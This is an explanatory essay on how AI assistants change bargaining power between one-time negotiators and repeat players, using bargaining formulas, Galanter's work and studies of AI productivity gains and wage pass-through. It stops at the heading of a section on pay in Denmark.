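# How AI assistance shifts bargaining power between novices and experienced parties

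## What bargaining power is and how an assistant could change it

Bargaining power is one side's ability to get terms in a negotiation close to those it would choose for itself. It matters wherever law and custom leave the terms to the parties, as with car prices, rents, salaries and insurance settlements. The two sides often differ greatly in experience. A first-time car buyer, a tenant or an injured driver may negotiate such terms once or twice in a lifetime, while the dealer, the landlord's agent and the insurer do so every working day.

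AI assistants, chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that run on large language models, have given inexperienced negotiators a cheap source of advice. They can explain a contract, estimate a fair price, draft a reply and, in some newer products, negotiate for the user. A person who argues better with this help does not necessarily get a better deal. Economists who study bargaining have a simple formula that separates these two effects.

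### The price of a car

Suppose a buyer would pay at most 20,000 for a particular used car, and the dealer would accept no less than 16,000. These limits are the two sides' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The 4,000 between them is the surplus, the value the sale creates beyond what the two would have without it. Any price between the limits leaves both better off, so haggling only decides how they split the 4,000. At 19,200, the dealer gains 3,200 and the buyer gains 800. The dealer's bargaining share, the fraction of the surplus it obtains, is then 0.8.

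A party's reservation value depends on its outside options, which are what it could get without a deal. The dealer stops at 16,000 because, say, a wholesale auction would pay that much. Negotiation teachers call a party's best outside option its BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). *PieArena* (2026), a test that ranks language models as negotiators, uses the same definition.

To predict where the price will fall between the limits, economists usually start from the Nash bargaining solution. The mathematician John Nash set four conditions for a reasonable agreement: neither side could gain more without the other losing, sides in identical positions gain equally, changing the units in which gains are measured does not change the outcome, and neither does removing options that would not have been chosen. Only the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains meets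 all four. For the car, that is a price of 18,000, which splits the gains evenly. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment in which language models haggle over cars, uses this midpoint as its reference and scores the seller's advantage as the seller's gain minus the buyer's. A price of 19,200 would give a score of 2,400.

Real bargainers are rarely so evenly placed. The generalised version, which *Bargaining Theory* sets out, drops the condition of equal treatment and raises each side's gain to a power that stands for its strength. With strengths of 0.8 for the dealer and 0.2 for the buyer, the predicted price p is the one that makes

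(p − 16,000)^0.8 × (20,000 − p)^0.2

as large as possible. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 0.8 / (p − 16,000) = 0.2 / (20,000 − p). The dealer's gain must therefore be four times the buyer's, which happens at 19,200. The same algebra with any other numbers gives

price = seller's minimum + seller's share × (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum).

Labour economists use a version of this for wages.

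### The experience gap and the power gap

An assistant could lower the price in two ways. It could coach the buyer to keep her limit to herself, wait before answering the first offer, and ask what the dealer paid. If that cuts the dealer's share to 0.6, the price falls to 16,000 + 0.6 × 4,000 = 18,400. Or it could leave her haggling unchanged and find her an equivalent car elsewhere for 17,500. She would then pay no more than 17,500 for this one, so the surplus shrinks to 1,500 and the price falls to 16,000 + 0.8 × 1,500 = 17,200, which is 1,200 less than with coaching. With both kinds of help she would pay 16,900.

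The experience gap is the difference between the sides in knowledge and negotiating skill. The power gap is the difference in outside options, resources and control over the rules, and it remains when both sides are equally skilled. Suppose the dealer's share would be 0.6 against an equally skilled buyer. The buyer's inexperience then cost her 800, the difference between 19,200 and 18,400. Even with equal skill, she would pay 400 more than in an even split, perhaps because the dealer can wait for another customer and she needs a car by Monday. If another customer is already offering 18,500, the dealer's minimum rises to that figure and the equally skilled buyer pays 18,500 + 0.6 × 1,500 = 19,400. This is more than the 19,200 the inexperienced buyer paid when she was the only customer.

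The gaps do not correspond exactly to the share and the limits in the formula, because inexperience can also worsen a buyer's outside option. If the car at 17,500 was on sale all along and any experienced buyer would have known where to look, the assistant has closed an experience gap that showed up as a poor outside option. If nobody else within reach is selling such a car, no assistant can provide that option.

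Studies of the used-car trade show how hard it is to tell the two apart from prices alone. Li, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets*, estimated that dealers earn a price premium for three reasons: they pick better cars to sell, they are better at matching cars to buyers, and they have greater bargaining power. Coaching a customer affects only the last of these. *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* studies such dealers when they buy stock from large sellers at wholesale auctions. It measures bargaining power as the fraction a party receives of what it would get if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and finds dealers and sellers about equal on average. So the dealer's edge over the public seems to disappear when the other party is also a professional. But large sellers have both experience and alternatives, and the comparison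 doesn't show which one removes the edge.

### Repeat players

The best-known account of why experienced parties win is *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the American legal scholar Marc Galanter. It asks how a legal system that treats everyone alike on paper could keep favouring the same people. The essay covers settlement talks as well as trials, since most disputes end in a bargain that both sides base partly on what they expect a court would do. Galanter divided the parties into "repeat players", who handle many similar cases and have little riding on any one of them, and "one-shotters", who rarely have a case. Insurers, prosecutors and finance companies are repeat players, while accident victims and divorcing spouses are one-shotters.

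One-shotters and repeat players are the ends of a scale, and a party's place on it depends on whom it faces. A car dealer is a repeat player when it deals with customers, but it is close to a one-shotter when the manufacturer cancels its franchise. According to research Galanter cites, a manufacturer in such a dispute could sensibly spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it might have settled for $10,000, because a good ruling would help it in all its later cases.

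The essay lists nine advantages of the repeat player. Advice can supply some of them.

| Repeat player's advantage | Can advice supply it to a one-shotter? |
|---|---|
| Knowing what is coming, and writing the standard contract | In part: an assistant can explain the contract, but the other side still wrote it |
| Expertise, specialists on call, low start-up costs | Largely |
| Friendly relations with clerks and officials | No |
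| A reputation that makes threats believable | No |
| Playing the odds over many cases | No: an assistant can estimate the odds, but the user still has one case |
| Lobbying over the rules | No |
| Settling weak cases and fighting strong ones, to shape precedent | No |
| Knowing which rules anyone enforces in practice | Largely |
| Spending what it takes to get a favourable rule enforced | In part, where the cost is paperwork |

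In the rows marked "no", the advantage comes from having many cases or a standing presence, which a person can't gain by learning about their own case. Playing the odds is the clearest example. An insurer that defends thousands of claims can treat a trial as one gamble among many. An injured driver with a single claim may learn from an assistant that the odds favour going to court and still be right to take the low, certain offer. Galanter notes that someone who never expects to meet the opponent again does have one advantage, because they can fight without fear of reprisal, provided their threat to fight is convincing.

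Galanter thought that little of the repeat player's success came from advantages that advice can supply. In his account, the parties' positions fix the shape of the contest, and personal competence matters only at the margin. The essay cites a study by Douglas Rosenthal in which "active" injury clients, who pressed their lawyers and sought second opinions, got better results. This suggests that coaching could help, but those clients came disproportionately from higher social classes, so confidence and money may explain part of the difference.

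A year later Galanter's *Afterword* (1975) measured the pattern. In the civil courts of Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee, organisations won outright 65% of the cases they brought against individuals, while individuals won outright 20% of the cases they brought against organisations. Part of this gap must be selection, because organisations bring many simple debt claims that are easy to win. But organisations also did better within almost every common type of case, and as defendants. Galanter conceded that there was no direct evidence that the repeat player's advantages caused the difference. He also left open whether organisations' superior capability came mainly from handling information or from having tactics that the other side lacks. That question matters for whether AI advice can even things up, because information is now easy to get but most of the tactics still require a long run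 of cases.

A later appraisal, *A Classic at 25*, goes further and argues that winning in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do well in life. If so, even excellent help with disputes would leave much of their power intact.

### Two meanings of "principal"

Organisations have to bargain through people. In negotiation and the law of agency, the principal is the party that a representative acts for and that the deal will bind, such as an insurer represented by a claims adjuster or a home-owner represented by an estate agent. AI developers also use "principal" for those on whose behalf a model acts and whose instructions it follows, which in ordinary use means the user.

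In the sense that matters for bargaining, a principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an assistant or agent acts. When a buyer consults her own assistant, she is both its user and its principal. If she types her questions into a chat window on the dealer's website, she is still the user, and the program may follow many of her instructions, but its principal in the sale is the dealer.

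Representatives also have their own interests, which is one of the few weaknesses of large repeat players. Galanter reports that insurers sometimes took big claims to trial when settling would have been better for the company, because signing off on a large payment could damage an employee's career.

### Four routes

A model can help the weaker side by giving it information, making it easier to persist, finding alternatives and improving its arguments.

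Information works largely by correcting the buyer's estimate of the dealer's limit. If she believes the dealer would lose money below 18,500, then 19,200 looks slightly better than an even split, since the midpoint between 18,500 and her own limit of 20,000 is 19,250. If she learns that the dealer's true limit is 16,000, she sees that the dealer is keeping four-fifths of the surplus. The internet offers an earlier example. *How the Internet Lowers Prices* (Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso, 2006) matched survey answers to sales records for 1,500 car purchases in California. Going online lowered prices because it told buyers what dealers had paid, and because online buying services referred them to dealers who charged less. Together, these effects lowered the price by 1.5%, or 22% of the dealer's average gross profit on a car. On our 19,200 car that is 288, as if the dealer's share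 of the surplus had dropped from 0.8 to about 0.73. Buyers who disliked haggling paid 1.5% less if they had researched the specific car they bought, but research did not lower the price for buyers who enjoyed haggling, presumably because they were already doing well without it.

The difficulty of persisting matters because people so often give up. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, a British legal-information site's summary of Galanter's 1974 essay, highlights his term "lumping it" for dropping a claim because of a lack of information or because pursuing it costs more than it is worth. In bargaining theory, persistence directly affects the price. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, and every round of delay makes the surplus worth less to both. When offers follow each other quickly, the shares depend only on how fast the surplus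 loses value for each side. If it loses value four times as fast for the buyer as for the dealer, the dealer gets 0.8 of it. If it loses value only one and a half times as fast, the dealer gets 0.6, which gives the coached buyer's price of 18,400 without any improvement in her arguments. An assistant that drafts the next letter in seconds removes some of the burden of another round, but she still needs the car by Monday.

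American courts offer early evidence of what happens when it becomes easier to persist with a dispute. *The New Pro Se*, which analyses about 2.8 million federal civil filings, finds that the proportion of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it. Some of that rise probably has other causes. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that filings began climbing in 2021, before the public launch of ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. Outcomes have changed little. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and 63% since, settlements went from roughly 20% to 23%, and people without lawyers still win fewer than 1% of their cases. Of these changes, only the small rise in settlements could reflect better bargaining, and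 the figures don't show whether the terms improved.

Finding alternatives changes the buyer's limit, and in the car example it was worth more than coaching. Scott Morton and Zettelmeyer found that minority buyers who used Autobytel.com, an online service that referred customers to dealers, paid nearly the same as white buyers, even though Hispanic buyers in general paid about 2% more than other consumers. They concluded that the internet most helped people whose characteristics put them at a disadvantage in negotiating.

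How far a rival offer lowers the price depends on how the bargaining works. The Nash formula splits the remaining surplus, which gives 17,200. In Rubinstein's model, an offer the buyer can take at any time only caps the price. The dealer matches 17,500 and goes no lower, because at that price she has no reason to leave.

Sellers can also adjust their prices in response to AI assistance. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a market in which human shoppers give quality too little weight, and an AI agent that buys for them corrects the mistake. With prices fixed, shoppers gain from wider choice and better selection. But shoppers who care more about quality are less sensitive to price, so once firms adjust prices, competition can soften and the product they would have bought anyway may cost more. Whether shoppers benefit overall depends on which products the platform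 carries.

Skill in argument, the route people tend to think of first, matters more in some negotiations than in others. *Does experience always pay?* (Slonim and Leider, 2006) cites two earlier experiments in which experienced players earned significantly more than inexperienced ones in games where one player's gain was exactly the other's loss. In the paper's own tests of four games without that property, the two groups earned statistically similar amounts in all four. Haggling over a single price has that property as long as it ends in a deal. Negotiating a job offer fits that description less well, because a start date and a location can be traded against the salary. Skill is also worth most to a buyer with no other offer. Cutting the dealer's share from 0.8 to 0.6 saves her 800 when the surplus is 4,000. Once she has the offer at 17,500, the same improvement saves her 300, or nothing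 if that offer acts as a ceiling on the price.

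## When AI helps novices more than experts, and when it does not

If an AI assistant improved a novice car buyer's haggling and the dealer's by the same amount, the gap in skill between them would stay the same. It narrows only when the buyer gains more or the dealer goes without. The best evidence on who gains more comes from workplaces, where employers count output and can give a tool to some staff before others. Early workplace experiments with language models found a lot of skill compression, a narrowing of the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers. Other studies, some from the same years, found that experienced or successful people gained more from the tool, and that the weakest sometimes did worse with it.

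### Support staff with an AI advisor

The clearest case of skill compression comes from a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. Its support staff answer customers' technical questions in text chats that last about 40 minutes, much of it spent identifying the problem. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 of these workers, most of them in the Philippines, as the company introduced an AI assistant.

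The assistant ran on a language model from OpenAI's GPT family. It followed each chat live and showed suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents only to the worker, who decided what to send. Workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average.

The company could not give the tool to everyone at once. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the budget covered a fixed number of licences. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that someone was always free to answer customers. As a result, through the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021, some people had the tool while others doing the same job in the same office were still waiting for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in each worker's output after getting the tool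 with the change over the same months among those still waiting.

The study's weak point here is that managers chose which workers got access first. If they favoured people who were about to improve anyway, that improvement would look like an effect of the tool. The researchers reran the analysis using the date on which the first member of a worker's team got access, which depends less on any one worker's prospects, and found a larger effect. In a small pilot, where the company randomly chose about half of some 50 workers to get access, the effect was about the same size as in the main sample.

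Their main measure was the number of customer problems a worker resolved per hour, which averaged about two before the tool arrived.

| Workers | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Lowest fifth by skill | +0.5 (36%) |
| Highest fifth by skill | None |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | None |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that AI assistance raised the productivity of less skilled and less experienced workers as a group by about 30%. On average, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed, but both fell slightly among the best workers. The suggestions may have distracted these workers, or they may have accepted passable replies where they would once have written better ones. The second explanation fits the finding that the best workers came to follow the suggestions as readily as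 everyone else, although they had less to gain from them.

New recruits who had the tool from their first day reached 2.5 resolved problems an hour in two months, while those without it took eight to ten. The raw figures also suggest that the weak workers' gains were not simply a recovery from a bad spell when the researchers ranked them. If they were, the top-ranked workers should have fallen back at the same time, and they did not.

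### What the tool passed on

The firm that supplied the tool had further trained the model on the software company's past chats, which it labelled by how long they took, whether they solved the problem, and whether a top performer had handled them. Good support workers have habits that are hard to put in a manual. For example, they ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. A model that learns which replies tend to end well can pick up such habits without anyone spelling them out. On this account, the tool passed the best workers' know-how to everyone else, and the best workers gained little because it only suggested what they already did.

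Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages as one way to test whether workers were learning from the AI tool or only copying its suggestions. During these outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, workers had to write their own replies. If they had only been copying, they should have returned to their old pace. Instead, they finished chats faster than they had before they ever used the tool. The improvement grew with use, from slight after one month to clear after three, and appeared only in workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. The researchers acknowledge a flaw in this evidence. Chats seemed to shorten even more during outages than in normal times, which probably means that the chats in those hours were different in kind.

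The researchers also had a language model score the workers' English for clarity and for how close it was to a native speaker's. Most workers already scored above 4 out of 5, but scores still rose after the tool arrived, more in the Philippines than in the United States. Low-skilled and high-skilled workers came to word their messages more alike. The similarity between the two groups rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For comparison, the best workers' messages from before the tool scored only 0.67 against their own messages from after it. Some of the convergence could come from changes in what customers were asking about.

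The tool's effect on unusual problems matters most for bargaining. Half of all chats were about payroll and tax or about account access, and the tool shortened these by about 10%. It shortened somewhat unusual chats by 14% and the rarest by 11%. The gain was largest for somewhat unusual chats because workers already knew how to handle common problems, such as resetting a password, and the model had few past examples of the rarest ones. When the researchers held a topic's overall frequency constant, chats got 15% shorter on the topics a worker had met least often and 10% shorter on the most familiar ones.

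A first-time car buyer or a tenant with a first rent dispute is in that favourable middle position. Her problem is new to her but common in the text that language models learn from. But the support tool's maker had also trained it on thousands of real cases labelled by result, an advantage that general chatbots usually lack. A tenant's assistant is unlikely to have a record of past rent negotiations showing which messages lowered the rent. Large landlords, insurers and dealers do hold such records.

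### Consultants, writers and people outside a firm

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment with highly trained staff. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. On 18 realistic consulting tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks than the control group, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Consultants who had scored below average on a similar task beforehand improved by 43%, and those who had scored above average improved by 17%. The stronger consultants still gained a good deal, unlike the best support staff.

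The researchers also chose a task because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with its staff. The figures alone looked sufficient, but details in the notes changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got it right, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to. The "jagged frontier" in the paper's title refers to the fact that a model can do one task and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person, and nothing in its fluent answers shows which tasks it can do.

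In the same year, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked a group of college-educated professionals to write short workplace documents, such as press releases, and gave half of them ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took about 40% less time, graders scored their work 18% higher, and the weaker writers gained most. According to lecture notes titled *Innovation Economics #1*, participants had spent about half their time on a rough draft and a quarter on editing, but with ChatGPT the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing doubled.

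All these figures are out of date as measurements of what AI can do. The support tool ran on a GPT model that predated ChatGPT, Noy and Zhang used the ChatGPT of early 2023, and the consultants used the GPT-4 of the same year. Developers have since replaced these models several times, and a current one might well solve the case that GPT-4 failed to solve. The studies are still useful because they show how the model's knowledge and the user's knowledge related to who gained.

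Those studies also compared people within one occupation, and often within one firm, which had already hired them for being able to do the job. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) instead ran an online experiment with adults whose schooling differed widely, which is closer to the range of people who sign leases. Everyone worked on the same business problem. AI closed about 75% of the gap between people with a high-school education and people with more schooling. In a later exercise without AI, the gap was still there.

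Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, accepts these results but doubts that they show much about inequality. Each experiment gives all its participants the same task, while in real labour markets people with different skills do different work. The objection is weaker for everyday bargaining, where rich and poor tenants alike have to read a lease and answer a letter about the rent. But it still matters there, because a tenant's result depends more on how she compares with the landlord's agent than with other tenants, and the agent has a different task, knows the building and usually makes the opening offer.

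### Where experience paid

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 advisor on WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the advisor made no difference to revenue and profits over five months. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, but struggling owners did about 8% worse than similar owners without the advisor. Both groups asked for advice, but the message logs suggest that the struggling owners asked about harder problems, for which generic advice was less useful. The owners chose their own questions, whereas the software company's support staff worked on questions that came from customers.

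Experts doing familiar work can gain nothing from AI, or do worse with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

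The AI slowed these programmers most on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They also reported that it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. The trial included no novices, so it can't show whether AI narrows the gap between them and experts. Like the figures for the best support staff, though, it shows that people gain little from a model with less knowledge than they have.

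That result has not lasted. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first group. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the original programmers' time by 18%, with an uncertainty range from 38% less time to 9% more, and the new recruits' time by 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. The true gains are probably larger, because many programmers refused to join rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

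People's own estimates are a poor substitute for such trials. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the programmers who had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The largest body of data on expertise is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which the user describes what a program should do and Claude writes and runs the code. In a typical session the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic had Claude read each transcript and rate how much the user seemed to know about the subject matter of the task, so an accountant who had never programmed but knew which bookkeeping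 rules a script had to enforce counted as an expert.

A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above, so a working knowledge brought most of the benefit. The gap was proportionally wider in sessions that ran into trouble, where experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices failed without producing a line of code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Each expert prompt led Claude to take about 12 actions and write about 3,200 words, compared with about five actions and 600 words for each novice prompt.

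These figures need care, partly because Anthropic sells the tool. Claude also rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session could therefore look like an expert's simply because it went smoothly. More importantly, nobody measured how the same users would have done without the tool. A novice who could never have written the program and now succeeds 15% of the time may have gained more than an expert who would have managed anyway. The data show that a gap remains when everyone has the tool, but not that the tool widened it.

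The same data show compression in sessions that produced code, where people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software workers. Knowing how to program mattered little because Claude could do that part, but knowing what the program was for still mattered a great deal. Similarly, a tenant who is new to negotiating may know best when the damp appeared and what the agent promised at the viewing, but an assistant can use those facts only if she knows to mention them.

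### What decides who gains

Most of these results fit some simple arithmetic. Suppose a task has a right answer, which a person working alone finds with probability *s* and a model finds with probability *q*. Someone who uses the model's answer unchanged is right with probability *q*, a gain of *q* − *s*. People with the lowest *s* gain most, and anyone whose *s* is higher than *q* does worse by relying on the model, as the consultants did on the case that GPT-4 got wrong.

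If the model is right with probability *q*, and the user notices and corrects a wrong answer with probability *c*, the user ends up right with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*. For example, a novice might be right 30% of the time alone and never catch the model's mistakes, while an expert might be right 80% of the time alone and correct three-quarters of the model's mistakes.

| How often the model is right | Novice is right | Expert is right | Gap in points |
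|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 30% | 80% | 50 |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| 70% | 70% | 92.5% | 22.5 |
| 95% | 95% | 98.75% | 3.75 |

With a poor model, the novice does worse than before and the gap widens, which resembles what happened to the struggling Kenyan owners when they asked about hard problems. With these numbers, the gap starts to narrow once the model is right more than a third of the time and nearly closes when the model is almost always right. The example leaves out the time spent checking, which is part of what slowed METR's programmers. It also assumes that the novice always trusts the model, but workers who ignore the model gain less. In the support study, output rose by about 10% for the fifth of workers who followed the suggestions least and by close to 25% for the fifth who followed them most.

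Better AI may widen the gap again, although by this reasoning it should keep closing it. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) explains why, using a model in which a job consists of several tasks and workers either do each one themselves or hand it to the technology. In many of the cases the paper studies, inequality falls as the technology improves and then rises.

In a made-up case, two people help the public write claim letters to insurers. The experienced one takes 10 minutes to decide what to ask for and 20 to draft the letter. The newcomer takes 30 and 60, so she writes a third as many letters. A tool that drafts in 20 minutes doesn't help the experienced one, but it cuts the newcomer's time from 90 minutes to 50, which raises her output to 60% of her colleague's. A tool that drafts instantly leaves only the deciding, which takes her colleague 10 minutes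 and her 30, so her output falls back to a third of her colleague's. If she had been slow at drafting but as quick as her colleague at deciding, either tool would have made them equally fast. The result depends on whether people who are weak at the part the tool does are also weak at the part it leaves to them. Benzell and Myers treat this correlation between skills as one of the two factors that decide the outcome, and the other is how workers' skills compare with the technology's.

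According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, researchers at Harvard Business School had 78 workers use AI on tasks outside their own field. AI made them about equally good at brainstorming, but when they carried out the work, people whose skills lay far from the subject did 13% worse than those who knew it. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) describes research on economists in which exposure to AI was associated with smaller differences by level of support and larger ones by seniority. AI may be replacing some of the help that well-supported researchers get from assistants, but not the experience needed to choose a research question. The researchers found only weak evidence that AI raised output on average, so the correlation is tentative.

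Novices gain most when the model can already supply the expertise and they can use its answer as it stands. This covers much of what a one-time bargainer needs, including what a lease clause means, what similar cars sell for and how to word a firm but polite reply. Experts gain more when the user has to choose the problem, direct the work or catch mistakes, and bargaining involves both kinds of task. For example, a tenant may ask for help objecting to a rent increase when the better question is whether the landlord gave proper notice of it, which an experienced tenants' adviser would check first. A model may raise the point unprompted, but the more it depends on the user to ask, the more the user's experience matters.

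Mistakes also do more harm in bargaining than in most of the work in these studies. A customer who gets a wrong answer from a support worker writes back to say that the problem is still there. But if a buyer offers too much because her assistant overvalued the car, the dealer gains by accepting and saying nothing. In the table's terms, the novice's *c* is low, and the dealer is the only person present who could raise it.

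### Whether the skill stays with the user

When a negotiation happens entirely in writing, a novice can have help with every message. In a showroom, on a phone call with an insurer or in a salary interview, she may have to rely on what she has learned. The crashes in the support study suggest that people can learn from an advisor, but other experiments have found the opposite.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had 354 people solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 73% and skipped 11%. A second experiment with 667 people controlled for differences in ability and found a smaller gap in the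 same direction, with 71% solved against 77%. The higher skip rate matters for bargaining in particular because many people with good claims drop them.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain instead. They had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them without it. Those who had used AI scored higher right afterwards and kept a smaller lead a week later. The lead lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The support staff fall somewhere between these two groups. They often sent the tool's words as their own, but unlike someone who buys a car once every ten years, they saw customers react in chat after chat and could learn what worked.

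People are also poor judges of what they have learned. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026) reports a three-month field experiment in patent drafting. The economist David Autor, who ran it with colleagues, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence". METR's programmers, who had years of experience, misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points. A buyer who reads a model's excellent advice the night before a negotiation may likewise overestimate how well she will haggle, and she has less experience to help her correct the mistake.

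## Who keeps the gain when workers become more productive

When an AI tool helps a support worker solve a third more problems an hour, her employer receives the extra output first. Whether she gets any of the gain depends on what she can negotiate, and the tool can change that too. Pass-through is the fraction of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. Researchers have so far found very little of it among users of AI chatbots.

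### The wage equation

The formula that set the price of the used car also works for a job. The worker is the seller. The least she would accept is the pay available to her elsewhere, and the most the employer would pay is the value of what she produces. So

wage = pay available elsewhere + worker's share × (output − pay available elsewhere).

Suppose a support worker produces output worth $30 an hour for her employer, could earn $18 at another firm, and gets a quarter of the difference on top of that $18. Her wage is 18 + 0.25 × 12 = $21, and her employer keeps $9. A tool then raises her output to $39. If other firms would still pay her $18, her wage rises to 18 + 0.25 × 21 = $23.25. She gets $2.25, or 25%, of the extra $9.

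But the tool may also lower what other firms would pay, because they have less reason to pay for someone who already knows the job if newcomers can learn it much faster. If their offers dropped to 16, her wage would be 16 + 0.25 × 23 = 21.75, and she would keep only 8% of the gain.

| What happens | Output | Pay elsewhere | Wage | Part of the extra 9 she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 30 | 18 | 21 | |
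| Tool, pay elsewhere falls by 3 | 39 | 15 | 21 | 0% |
| Tool, pay elsewhere falls by 2 | 39 | 16 | 21.75 | 8% |
| Tool, pay elsewhere holds | 39 | 18 | 23.25 | 25% |
| Tool, pay elsewhere rises by 9 | 39 | 27 | 30 | 100% |

With a share of a quarter, each unit of pay available elsewhere adds 0.75 to her wage, while each unit of output adds only 0.25. This is why a drop of 3 in other firms' offers cancels a rise of 9 in what she produces. In general,

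pass-through = share + (1 − share) × (change in pay elsewhere ÷ change in output).

The last row of the table shows the textbook result for a competitive labour market. If the extra 9 came from a skill she could take anywhere, rival firms would bid up her pay until she received all of it. If it came from the employer's own investment, rivals would have no reason to offer her more, and the investment would not change her pay. An AI tool falls somewhere between these cases. She can take a chatbot she pays for herself to her next job, but everyone competing with her for that job can use it too.

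Most studies compare percentages instead of amounts, which gives larger numbers for the same change. In the example where pay elsewhere stays the same, a 30% rise in output raises pay by 10.7%, a ratio of 36%. In the example where pay elsewhere falls by 2, the ratio is 12%.

### Why skill compression can weaken both novices and experts

In the equation, a tool could lower an expert's wage without making her worse at her job. Say she produces 40 an hour and could earn 28 elsewhere, so her wage is 31. The tool adds nothing to her output, as happened with the best support staff. She had bargaining power because few people could do her work. With the tool, cheaper recruits can do nearly the same work, so other firms would now offer her only 24. Her wage would then fall to 24 + 0.25 × 16 = 28. Employers rarely cut pay outright, so she would probably lose this money through smaller raises over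 several years.

Much of the novice's productivity gain comes from a tool that her employer owns. At a firm without the tool, she would keep only what she has learned from using it. At a firm that has it, she would be as productive as she is now, but so would the next applicant after a short training course. That firm has no reason to pay her much more than it would cost to hire the other applicant. The pay she could get elsewhere rises only if firms with such tools want more staff and have to compete for them.

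### Paying for the chats that trained the model

Much of what other staff learned from the support tool came from the best agents' past chats, which raises the question of whether the company owed those agents anything for it.

The argument for paying them is that their wages covered answering customers, but the company also used the records of those answers to build a product that keeps working after they leave. If the expert in the example above loses 3 an hour because the tool has spread her methods, her own chats helped cause that loss. The argument against is that employers normally own what staff write at work, and have long asked their best people to train recruits or write manuals without paying them a royalty. It would also be hard to work out what each person was owed, since the model learned from the labels on bad chats as well as good ones.

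Even if the agents have a good claim, no single agent has the bargaining power to press it. The supplier had thousands of chats to train the tool on, and leaving out one agent's would hardly have changed the result. If she refuses to let the company use hers, it can still get a tool almost as good, so her consent creates almost no surplus for her to share. All the top agents together could withhold something valuable, so a payment is more likely to come from a collective agreement than from individual requests. The agents would have to reach that agreement before the company hands over the records, because they have little left to withhold once the model has learned from those records.

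### Pay in Denmark

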